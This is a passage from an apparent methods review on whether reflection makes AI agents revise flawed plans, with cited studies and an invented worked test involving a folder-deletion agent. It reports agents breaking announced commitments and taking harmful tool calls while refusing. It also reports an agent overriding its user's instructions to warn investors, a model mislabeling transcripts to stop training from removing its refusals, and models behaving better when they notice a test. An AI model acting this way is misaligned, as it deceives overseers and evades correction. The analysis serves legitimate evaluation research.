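In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a reflection after each round. They broke every commitment in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their payoffs stayed at about $2.00 throughout, which is what diners get when everyone orders the expensive dish. The rate of broken commitments fell because the agents mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish, not because reflection led them to order it.

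In the Public Goods game, we can also use average payoffs to calculate how much agents contributed. Each agent starts with five tokens and contributes some of them to a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. If the average contribution is *c*, the average payoff is 5 − *c* + 1.5*c*, or 5 + 0.5*c*. The contributions below follow from the average payoffs that Shi and colleagues report.

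| Model and game | Broken commitments, first and last round | Behavior, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% and 21% | Expensive dish in both |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% and 5% | Average contribution of 0.2 and 0.1 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 100% and 8% | Average contribution of 0 and 2.1 tokens |

The say-do gap shrank in all three cases, but only Claude's behavior in the Public Goods game changed much. An agent that used to say it would archive a folder and then deleted it could likewise close its gap by announcing the deletion. The developer would then have an accurate warning and a chance to intervene, but the agent would still plan to delete the files.

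Reflection alone may not explain even the change in Claude's announcements. The reflection prompt listed everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. Claude then wrote a trust score and a short assessment for each of the other players, and only these notes carried over to the next round. Claude therefore had evidence that the others had announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and an agent gains little from a promise that nobody believes. This is learning from feedback, which the reflection passed on to the next round.

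To separate the effect of reflecting from the effect of seeing the results, researchers could show some groups the results without asking them to reflect, and ask others to reflect without seeing the results. Only an improvement in the second condition could count as intrinsic self-correction. Agents in the same group aren't independent, just as branches of one transcript aren't, so each single-round figure is based on 20 groups, not 100 independent decisions.

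In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the same six games for a single round instead of repeated rounds. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have had intentions of their own to revise. The result shows that a commitment in the context doesn't guarantee the action, but it is only weak evidence of how often models abandon plans they made themselves.

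### Reasoning before giving advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to the values it states. For each of several thousand personal dilemmas, a model rated whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral toward ten values, such as security and tradition. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to give the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model identified which values the advice promoted or discouraged.

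The table shows how well stated values agree with advice on 500 dilemmas. The score weights the three ratings equally. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | −0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | −0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | −0.043 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | +0.021 |

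Reasoning lowered agreement in three models and raised it in one. All four differences were statistically significant but small compared with how far every score fell below 1. Some of that gap comes from the method. The judge agreed only moderately well with human annotators (kappa of about 0.62). Advice that left out a value counted as neutral toward it, so a reply could lose points for not mentioning every value the model had endorsed. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

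The experiment also treats the first ratings as the standard, so it can't distinguish a lapse from an improvement. A model might rate tradition as worth encouraging, conclude while reasoning that tradition is causing the user's trouble, and give better advice as a result, but its agreement score would fall. Asking for the ratings again after the reasoning would add the missing restated position to the record and show whether the advice matched it.

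Whether advice is a fair test of action depends on the system. A chatbot acts only through its replies, and bad advice can harm the person who follows it. For an agent with tools, advice is another statement, because the model could advise a developer to archive the folder and still delete it when given control of the server. The models in this study had also stated general values in a separate prompt, not a plan that stayed in their context. The results are therefore evidence that reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's statements consistent with one another, but only indirect evidence about what an agent will do.

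Rakshit and colleagues built a system that compared GPT-4o's output with its stated values and rewrote it. Rewriting the final advice raised agreement from 0.451 to as much as 0.577, while repairing the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. This comparison is biased toward rewriting the advice, because the system selected rewrites with the same judge that later scored them. But people who compared the replies without knowing which was which also preferred the rewritten advice to the original in 65% to 68% of comparisons, excluding ties, versus 57% to 60% for advice based on repaired reasoning. For the folder agent, this suggests checking the command just before it runs, in addition to reviewing the plan.

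### Promises an agent cannot keep

An agent may also fail to follow its revised plan because it lacks the means. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler may promise to remind a user about the rent tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes.

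Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar follow-ups to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about what the software allowed, the models made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7%. The automatic checker flagged too many replies, but the combined rate was still at least 31.5% excluding its estimated false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of replies, although it was also the judge.

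When the small models had a scheduler, their failure rate fell to 14.8%. Some still promised reminders without setting them, which happened in 7.6% of the promises that required a tool call. These are say-do gaps in the strict sense, because the models could have set the reminders.

Stating the software's limits in the prompt reduced the failure rate from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Detecting bad replies and having the model rewrite them worked better, cutting failures by 42.5 percentage points in the setup without tools. The rewrites corrected what the model said without changing its tool calls, so the user still had no reminder but at least knew to set one.

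The folder agent could likewise offer to archive the folder overnight, although its software stops when the conversation ends, or promise to ask before any future deletion, although it keeps no memory between sessions. Before the test, the investigator should confirm that the agent can carry out both plans from the saved state, and that it has enough space and permission to write to the other drive. Otherwise, an agent that meant to archive the folder would appear to have ignored its own plan. If the context already shows that the other drive is read-only, the archive plan belongs with the other flawed plans. If the agent can learn this only by trying, going back to deletion is a response to new information.

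### Tool calls that contradict the reply

Agents also break promises that they could easily keep. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), the instructions told agents to open a set of files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, agreed in all ten sessions and then took a shortcut in all ten. Overall compliance rose from 0% to about 75% in the experiment that removed the tools for such shortcuts, so the gap depended heavily on which tools the agents had. Nine people who read only the replies identified none of the 15 sessions in which an agent had complied, which is another reason to score actions from the log.

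Shin measures the gap as the share of sessions in which the agent agrees minus the share in which it complies. This works when an agent always agrees but can fail badly otherwise. An agent that agrees in half of its sessions and complies only in the other half would score zero, even though it broke every promise it made. The investigator should instead compare the statement and the action within each session.

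Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, looked for cases where a model refuses an action while taking it. They asked 30 models to do clearly unethical office tasks, such as hiding female job applicants, and gave them the tools to do so. In 16,822 of about 194,000 runs, a model made a tool call that could have had an effect. A judge found a harmful call together with a refusal or ethical objection in 8.57% of those runs, which is under 1% of all runs. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout, while GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such calls.

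The 8.57% figure is uncertain because a third of the judge's labels for this category were wrong in a small human check. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those labeled as say-do gaps changed a file, record or setting.

The order of events matters too. The judge read each model's final reply along with all the session's calls, so some objections may have come after the harmful call. An agent that writes "I shouldn't delete this folder" after deleting it has given a misleading report or had second thoughts too late, but it has not broken a stated intention. The folder agent's restated plan counts only if it comes before the first command that carries out either plan.

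### Scoring announced and unannounced changes

For runs that start from the plan to delete, the main outcomes fit in a small table.

| Restated plan | The agent deletes the folder | The agent archives the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | First plan carried out | Unannounced change |
| Archive | Announced change not carried out | Announced change carried out |

Some runs fit none of these cells. The agent may ask the developer for permission, choose a third plan or stop before doing anything. The investigator should count these runs separately and decide in advance how many steps the agent has to act.

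If an agent announces a change but doesn't carry it out, only its statement has changed, and this shouldn't count as a change of action. The investigator can first check the log for new information that might explain the reversal, such as the agent finding that the other drive was full before it went back to deleting. If there was none, the investigator can cut the transcript just after the restated plan and let the agent continue from there many times. One deletion in 100 continuations would be an unlucky draw, though still a serious one on a real server, while 40 would mean that the announcement had little effect on what the agent did. As in the earlier test of the first announcement, the investigator can measure how much the restated plan contributes by removing it from some copies of the transcript.

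If the agent says it will delete the folder but then archives it without announcing the change, the run counts both as a change of action and toward the say-do gap. The files survive, but a developer who read the restated plan would have expected a deletion. The gap matters even when the action is safe, because an agent whose statements don't predict its safe actions may also take harmful ones without warning.

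Mismatches between announcement and action should be counted agent by agent, because the two kinds can cancel out in the totals. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents announce the archive plan after reflecting, and 45 of them follow it. Of the 40 that still announce deletion, 8 archive the folder anyway. The totals, 60 announcements and 53 archives, differ by only 7 percentage points, but 23 agents did not do what they announced.

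The control runs also need counts of both announcements and actions. If 10 of 100 control agents announce the archive plan after being asked again and 12 archive the folder, reflection raised announcements by 50 percentage points and archiving, which is what affects the files, by 41.

Asking the agent to restate its plan may change what it does, because models tend to stick to what they have written. Some runs should therefore go straight from the reflection to the commands. Others should continue from the first announcement with no question, to show how often the agent drops the deletion anyway.

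## When the plan under review is harmful

In the folder case, the developer asks for something reasonable and the agent overlooks a risk. Agents can also form plans that nobody should carry out, either because a user asks for something harmful or through their own reasoning. Reflection would be a useful safeguard if models dropped such plans when they reviewed them. But the same ability might lead an agent to reconsider aims that its developers want it to keep.

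### Reasoning that starts badly

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first tested how well models recover from unsafe reasoning without special training. For 313 harmful requests, they had four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters continue a chain of thought whose first 200 words came from a smaller, less safe model. The average share of safe replies fell from 58% to 37%. When the opening words came from the safest model instead, the average for the other four models in the group rose from 44% to 64%. The models mostly continued in the direction the opening had taken.

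Openings written by a weak model lowered accuracy less on competition math, by 1 to 7 points. The weak model could solve 78% of these problems itself, so many of its openings were probably heading toward a correct solution.

Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final reply to a clean prompt, so the model gets little practice at recovering from a flawed start.

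### Practice at recovering

Their method, RECAP, gives the model that practice. For half of the safety prompts used in training, the model's reasoning begins with up to 500 words that another model wrote. If the request is harmful, this opening favors complying. If it is harmless but sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, the opening favors refusing. The model then continues from there, and the reward depends only on its final reply, so it has to abandon the opening to do well.

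The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. An attempt with reward *R*ᵢ gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation),

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Only the words after the opening count, so the model doesn't learn to write flawed openings itself. Training skips a prompt if all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, since there is nothing to compare. RECAP can therefore only strengthen recoveries that the model already makes now and then.

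The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training used the same prompts without the flawed openings.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to openly harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, with unsafe reasoning already begun | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
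| Helpful replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |

The last row shows that RECAP didn't simply make the model refuse more, whereas some of the safety gained from ordinary training came from extra refusals. RECAP improved safety over ordinary training by a similar amount in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the two methods left that model equally helpful. Three people also rated 250 replies, and their ratings were close to those of the automatic judges. They judged 92.8% of RECAP's replies safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary training.

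This training works only if the supplied openings are flawed. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning for the harmful requests, the model was less safe than after ordinary training, presumably because it could earn the reward by following that reasoning. Safety also fell when every harmful request came with a flawed opening, because the model then had no practice at starting well.

RECAP also made the model reflect more often. On the disguised requests, where the model wrote all of its own reasoning, it reflected in 74.2% of cases after RECAP and 43.9% after ordinary training.

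In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train reflection more directly. They cut off a model's harmful replies at random points and have a stronger model identify the problem and change course in a new passage. They train the first model to imitate these passages, then have it practice on its own with reinforcement learning. They report that the trained model resists over 90% of attacks that hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task.

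This second stage rewards reflection as well as safety. A harmless reply scores 1 point, or 1 + *λ* if it contains a reflection, while a harmful reply scores 0, or −*λ* if it contains one. A model that would have refused anyway can get a higher score by writing a reflection first. After such training, the number of reflections is a poor measure of how often they are needed. RECAP never rewards reflection itself, so the rise in reflection from 43.9% to 74.2% is more informative.

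### Whether a trained recovery is the model's own

A model trained to recover can still be revising its plan. All of a model's habits come from training, including the habit of planning, and Bratman's conjecture about planning machines already allows designers to choose when a machine reconsiders. Whether a recovery is a revision depends on whether the reflection contributes to the change during the run.

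The evidence that reflection makes replies safer is mixed. Training with RECAP raised the rate of reflection on disguised requests by 30 percentage points but the rate of safe replies by only 14 to 16, so many of the extra reflections probably made no difference to the outcome. In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning and made the model reply immediately, so it had no chance to reflect in its reasoning. The Llama model trained with RECAP still gave safe replies 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training.

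That is good for safety, because someone who controls the reasoning doesn't automatically control the reply. It also means that a model that refuses after reflecting might have refused without the reflection. The Python example in the paper is a mild case. The opening states that the model will refuse and won't give any instructions. The trained model continues by offering "alternative solutions", and its reply then explains how to stop the process. It never takes back the refusal, so a reader who relied on the stated intention would have expected a different reply.

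Other results look more like reconsideration. When the reasoning started from an unsafe opening someone else had written, 69% of the model's first reflections came after the first quarter of what it wrote, and 12% came in the last quarter. So the model wasn't just reacting to the switch from that text to its own. In one transcript, it worked out that a disguised request concerned weapon parts, started to consider it, and only then objected. The model with ordinary training also worked this out but went on to help.

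However, the unsafe openings were not the model's own plans, and models can give up a planted statement far more readily than one they made themselves, as Gemma 3 did with its city latitudes. The test with disguised requests avoids this problem, but it compares two differently trained models rather than a plan and its revision. A closer test would take runs in which the trained model starts a harmful plan of its own and then objects, and resample the objection, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail reasoning.

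### A harmful plan that never appears

A test of whether reflection stops harmful plans only works if the models propose some harmful plans. Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran into this problem in *Narration-of-Thought* with a prompt that makes a model reason in the form of a story. Before committing to an action, the model has to name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the decision, follow the consequences two steps ahead and state what is uncertain. On everyday dilemmas, models given the prompt considered more people and acknowledged more unknowns.

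Cooper and Velásquez then tested the story prompt on two published scenarios in which an agent can blackmail an executive or leak files to a competitor. They ran four models in each scenario, three times with the story prompt and three times with an ordinary instruction to think step by step. No model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. Cooper and Velásquez had decided beforehand that if no model misbehaved under the ordinary instruction, they would report that the scenarios couldn't measure the story prompt's effect, and they did.

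They suspect that developers have trained their models on these scenarios, which have been public for some time. The models may also have recognized the scenarios as a famous test. Either way, the sample was too small to show that the behavior has disappeared. Even the 24 runs with the ordinary instruction are compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and the three runs of a single model in a single scenario with a rate of up to 63%.

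Counting only clear refusals would have led to the misleading conclusion that careful thought made the models less safe. In the blackmail scenario, none of the 12 runs with the story prompt ended in a clear refusal, whereas most runs with the ordinary instruction did. The story prompt made the models write so much that they hit the length limit before they could finish declining, but what they had written by then rejected the blackmail every time.

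The story prompt also comes before the agent has made any plan, so even a large effect would have shown that the prompt improves first plans, not that it leads the agent to revise them. Studying revision requires a scenario in which the agent announces the harmful plan in a fair share of runs, and a control condition that starts from the same transcripts to avoid selection bias.

### A misleading notice and a late warning

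Lynch and colleagues found a scenario that does produce harmful plans. In it, GPT-5.5 works as an agent on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. Marcus asks it to tell the investors that $180,000 is left to distribute, but the accounts hold about $217,000, and the records show a $35,000 "consulting fee" to Marcus.

In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, then found a draft reconciliation that subtracted the fee and contained an instruction not to mention the $217,000 figure to investors. It told the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it warned the investors in writing not to rely on the notice. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognized that the notice would understate what the investors were owed and refused to send it.

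In the first run, the agent found a new document between the notice and the warning, so at least part of its apparent change of heart was probably a response to new information. GPT-5.5 objected earlier in the neighboring run, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation. Lynch and colleagues had another model play Marcus and the other characters, and it improvised, so the two runs differed in more than GPT-5.5's random token choices. Comparing them is therefore not the same as branching from one saved transcript.

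New evidence did not always make a model stop, either. In a third run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and then read about the payment and the lawyer's instruction to wait for approval. It still drafted a reassuring reply to a suspicious investor and removed the payment from a company file. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes. Before sending anything, Gemini 3 Flash called the request a red flag in its reasoning and mentioned a possible cover-up, but it sent the notices anyway.

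The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from giving that knowledge weight when acting. Reflection could help with the second by reminding the model of a consequence it already knows. However, the Gemini run shows that a model can write down the consequence and still go ahead.

To separate the possible causes, an investigator could save the transcript just before the notice goes out and continue it under four conditions. The percentages below are invented and show how often the agent decides not to send the notice.

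| | Without the incriminating record | With the incriminating record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | 10% | 60% |
| Open request to reflect | 15% | 65% |

In these results, the record accounts for 50 percentage points and the request to reflect for 5. If the bottom row were 15% and 90%, reflection would mostly be helping the agent use the record. The branches have to start before the agent sends the notice, because it can't revise a plan it has already carried out. The warning in the first run was an attempt to repair the damage, not a revision of the plan.

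Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a second failure rather than a correction. The agent used private information from its user's laptop, against his instructions, to take a step that it couldn't undo. If it had been wrong about the fraud, it could have done Marcus serious harm. Lynch and colleagues would have preferred the agent to refuse further help and say so. The first run therefore belongs under "changed but not fixed" in the scoring table for plans. A test that checked only whether the agent had stopped helping Marcus would have given the run full marks.

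### Changes that come from noticing a test

Harmful scenarios often look like tests, and a model that detects this may behave better for that reason alone. The effect can be large in recent models. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, with no argument against cheating or request to reconsider, reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single task.

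Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). During safety audits, Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. A judge connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little indication of how much test awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

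A request to reflect on a harmful plan can work the same way as peralice's extra line, because it suggests that someone is checking. If Fable 5.2 abandoned a plan after such a request, the drop from 34% to 7% shows how much of the change could come from that suggestion. One control is to add a line about being measured to every condition, including the re-ask. Another is to add the line to half the runs in each condition and see whether reflection still makes a difference in the runs without it.

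### Stepping back too far

The danger discussed so far is that an agent reconsiders its plans too little. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that an agent could also become too good at reconsidering them.

They picture an agent's plan as a stack, with general aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. The folder agent's stack might run from looking after the developer's interests to keeping the server working to freeing disk space to deleting the folder. *Stepping back* means dropping one or more items from the bottom and planning again from what remains. An agent that switches from deleting the folder to archiving it has stepped back by one level.

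Lucassen and colleagues propose that an agent should step back when planning afresh from some level, with everything it now knows, would change its next action. Otherwise, stepping back wastes time because the agent arrives at the same plan. If the agent doesn't step back when it should, it keeps working on a plan that it would abandon if it looked.

The argument is that developers will train agents to abandon strategies that aren't working, because long tasks require this skill. To be useful in unfamiliar situations, the skill has to be general, and a general skill may apply at any level, from immediate strategies to high-level aims. If an agent would give up a high-level aim after examining it, a sufficiently general habit of reconsidering will lead it to examine that aim and give it up. Such an agent could behave well for a long time simply because it had never examined that aim.

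The last two steps are open to doubt. An agent might learn to revise its methods freely and leave its aims alone, like the mixed agent that Rao and Georgeff describe. The rule also compares each item with what the agent would plan from the levels above it, and the highest aim has no level above it. A reason to drop that aim would have to come from somewhere else, such as a conflict with another aim. Lucassen and colleagues expect real agents only to approximate the rule, since replanning from every level before every action would be slow, but they worry that more capable agents will approximate it more closely.

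The researchers tested two parts of the argument on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now very old models. In the first test, a model had to solve quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They interrupted the solution every 50 characters and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 answered yes more often just before it actually switched, as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't.

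This result depends on the wording of the question. Several versions passed the researchers' checks but led to quite different answers, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that don't factor, but both of their printed examples factor. One reduces to *x*² − 16*x* + 39 = 0, which is (*x* − 13)(*x* − 3) = 0. In some of the switches they measured, the model may therefore have abandoned a method that was working.

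The second test checked for contradictory preferences by having the models choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. The models sometimes preferred card A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 produced fewer of these cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether it wanted to remove a cycle, GPT-4 said yes every time under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept the cycle.

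Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more willing to change unstable preferences once they examine them. But fixing a contradictory ranking of cards corrects a mistake by the standards of the game. Neither experiment tested whether a model would give up honesty or obedience to the developer, which would be a different kind of change. Reflection could go wrong in this way, but these results are weak evidence that it will.

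The folder test could cover this risk by recording each level of the stack before and after reflection. An agent that decides to archive the folder instead of deleting it has kept the aim of freeing space, while one that decides the developer shouldn't be running these experiments, and leaves the disk full, has abandoned that aim. If the test recorded only the plan to delete, it would count both as changed plans and miss this difference.

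### Acting to protect a value

Models may also act to keep their values instead of reconsidering them. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes that models sometimes consider how their present behavior will affect later versions produced by training, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. A model could use the same reasoning to protect bad values as easily as good ones.

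A model can also be wrong about what training rewards. OpenAI says a model may correctly recognize that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. If a model acts on such a mistake to protect its values, it could do harm and gain nothing.

Lynch and colleagues give controlled evidence that a concern about training can change what a model does. They asked models to judge 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt said the same about the "compliant" label, it gave the wrong label in 3.3% of calls. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence caused the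 difference. When Opus 4.8 could decline to answer, it mostly did, but it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

Models from other companies did this much less, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models are especially likely to approve of. The result affects how to score the tests in this section, because the judge may share the values at stake. Opus 4.8's error rate was 18.9% when the prompt said that the judge was part of a training pipeline but not how the labels would be used, and 15.6% when the prompt mentioned neither. A stricter definition of compliance worked better. With it, Opus 4.8 labeled 92.2% of calls correctly even when the prompt said that doing so would train the refusals away.

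## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an open request to reflect makes the folder agent drop bad plans and keep good ones. The test data are invented, but the situation is realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's complaint that Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted years of teaching materials while reorganizing folders, instead of archiving the files it couldn't categorize. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, describes a developer who used an AI assistant to clear junk from a computer and lost 700 gigabytes of data.

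### Six thousand runs from 200 transcripts

The investigator writes 200 server scenarios. In 100 of them, chosen at random, the directory listing shows a complete backup of the folder. The agent works through each scenario until it announces that it will delete the folder, and the investigator saves the transcript at that point. Deletion is sound in the 100 scenarios with a backup and flawed in the 100 without one. The investigator has already varied the facts and confirmed that the announcements affect what the agent does next.

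Each transcript then branches into three conditions:

- **Re-ask:** The developer asks the agent to state its plan.
- **Filler:** The developer asks the same question, but the software first inserts neutral text as long as a typical reflection.
- **Open reflection:** The developer asks the agent to consider whether its plan still stands and then state its plan.

The filler has to be empty enough not to distract the agent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first tried a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the model's answers were about the trip. Repeated dots and a repeated stock sentence avoided this. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) replaced a reflection prompt with the sentence "Let me continue the reasoning."

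With ten continuations per condition, the test has 200 × 3 × 10 = 6,000 runs. The investigator words each request five ways and runs two continuations for each wording. The agent's tools are off until it has restated its plan in one line. It then carries out the plan on a disposable copy of the server.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) ran a real experiment of similar size and design. They resumed 12 models from 129 saved points, each just after an agent had made an error, and varied how much help the models got. Their main study ran each combination only once, so it can't show how much a model's behavior varies from a single starting point. The ten continuations in the folder test are meant to measure that variation.

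### How often the plan changed

| Condition | Flawed plans changed | Sound plans changed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ask | 12% | 12% |
| Filler | 15% | 13% |
| Open reflection | 45% | 17% |

Someone who saw only the last row might report that the agent reconsiders 45% of its flawed plans when prompted. But a third of that figure would have occurred with filler. The excess change rates are

flawed plans: 45% − 15% = 30 points,

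sound plans: 17% − 13% = 4 points,

and discrimination is 30 − 4 = 26 points.

Filler raised the change rate by only 1 to 3 points over a plain re-ask, so the extra text had little effect by itself. With filler, the change rates for flawed and sound plans were close, so weaker commitment to the flawed plans is unlikely to explain the discrimination.

### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two conditions question by question, which here means transcript by transcript. If a transcript's plan changes in 6 of 10 reflection runs and 1 of 10 filler runs, its difference is 0.5. Suppose the standard deviation of these differences is 0.35 across the flawed transcripts and 0.25 across the sound ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of transcripts gives the standard error, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval:

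flawed plans: 1.96 × 0.35/√100 = 0.069, or about 7 points,

sound plans: 1.96 × 0.25/√100 = 0.049, or about 5 points,

discrimination: 1.96 × √(0.035² + 0.025²) = 0.084, or about 8 points.

The effect on flawed plans is therefore between 23 and 37 points, and discrimination is between 18 and 34. Both are clearly above zero.

The interval for sound plans runs from −1 to 9 points, so the test didn't detect an effect on them, though one may still exist. For such results, Kaplan's method is to use a 90% interval to report how large an undetected effect could be. Here, reflection could be unsettling up to about an additional 8% of sound plans. By Miller's sample-size formula, an investigator would need (2.8 × 0.25/0.04)², or about 306, sound transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point effect.

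Treating the 1,000 runs in each group as independent would wrongly shrink the margin for flawed plans from 7 points to about 4. Doubling the continuations to 20 per transcript would leave the margin above 6 points, while doubling the number of flawed transcripts would reduce it to about 5.

The 200 scenarios must also be truly different. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74. If the investigator had made the flawed transcripts by changing the file names in ten basic scenarios, and results from the same basic scenario were as strongly correlated, the 7-point margin would grow to about 19 points. The increase can be much smaller,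 because Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.03 among programming tasks from the same software project. A pilot would show which correlation is closer to that of the investigator's scenarios.

Two further problems could make the margins slightly too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 yes-or-no scores and found that standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar shortfall in small tests whose intervals ignored the effect of prompt wording. Neither problem could plausibly erase a 30-point effect, but either could matter for the 4-point one.

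The investigator can check the whole procedure with a *null test*, which compares two sets of runs from the same condition. Splitting the ten re-asks per transcript into two groups of five should give a difference close to zero. When Kaplan compared repeated samples from 40 versions of two models on one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

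### Whether the new plans were better

The investigator grades each new plan against the requirements chosen before the test. Suppose 420 of the 450 changes to flawed plans after reflection produced a sound plan, and the other 30 produced another flawed one, such as one that moves the folder to a drive the server wipes every night. After filler, 135 of the 150 changes produced a sound plan. Reflection therefore fixed an extra 28.5% of the flawed plans compared with filler.

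Most changes to sound plans were harmless. Suppose reflection broke 50 of the 1,000 sound plans and filler broke 35, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If 5% of the agent's plans are flawed in normal use, reflection would fix about 14 of every 1,000 plans and break about 14, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a broken plan matters compared with a fixed one. The 1.5-point estimate is also so uncertain that the number of broken plans could be several times higher.

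### From the new plan to the action

The agent counts as having abandoned the deletion if the folder survives, or if a complete copy existed before the agent removed the original. On flawed plans, the agent abandoned the deletion in 38% of reflection runs and 14% of filler runs. Reflection therefore increased abandonment by 24 percentage points, compared with a 30-point effect on the stated plan.

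| Outcome, out of 1,000 runs on flawed plans | Filler | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Announced a change and abandoned the deletion | 130 | 365 |
| Announced a change but deleted the folder | 20 | 85 |
| Announced no change but abandoned the deletion | 10 | 15 |
| Announced no change and deleted the folder | 840 | 535 |

The 7-point difference between 45% and 38% is a net figure. After reflection, the agent announced a change in 450 runs but deleted the folder anyway in 85 of them. In another 15 runs, it abandoned the deletion without having announced a change. These mismatches partly cancel, leaving a difference of 70 runs. The say-do gap counts both kinds, so it is 100 out of 1,000 runs, or 10%.

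The command log can show why most of the 85 announcements were broken. Suppose that in 25 runs the agent found the other drive full and went back to deleting, which was a response to new information. In another 20, it tried to archive but failed because it removed the original before the copy was complete. In the remaining 40, it ran the delete command without trying to archive anything. Only those 40 runs suggest that the new plan did not affect what the agent did, and sampling new continuations from the restated plan would show whether those deletions happened by chance.

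An agent can also delete something it never planned to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* mentions a "fatal variable collision" in its account of the loss. Even a sensible, reviewed plan doesn't protect against a faulty command, which is another reason to check which files survived.

### Three results that would mean something else

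The next table keeps the reflection rate on flawed plans at 45% and changes the other results. Each cell gives the number for filler first, then the number for reflection.

| Result | Flawed plans changed | Sound plans changed | Deletion of the only copy abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result | 15%, 45% | 13%, 17% | 14%, 38% |
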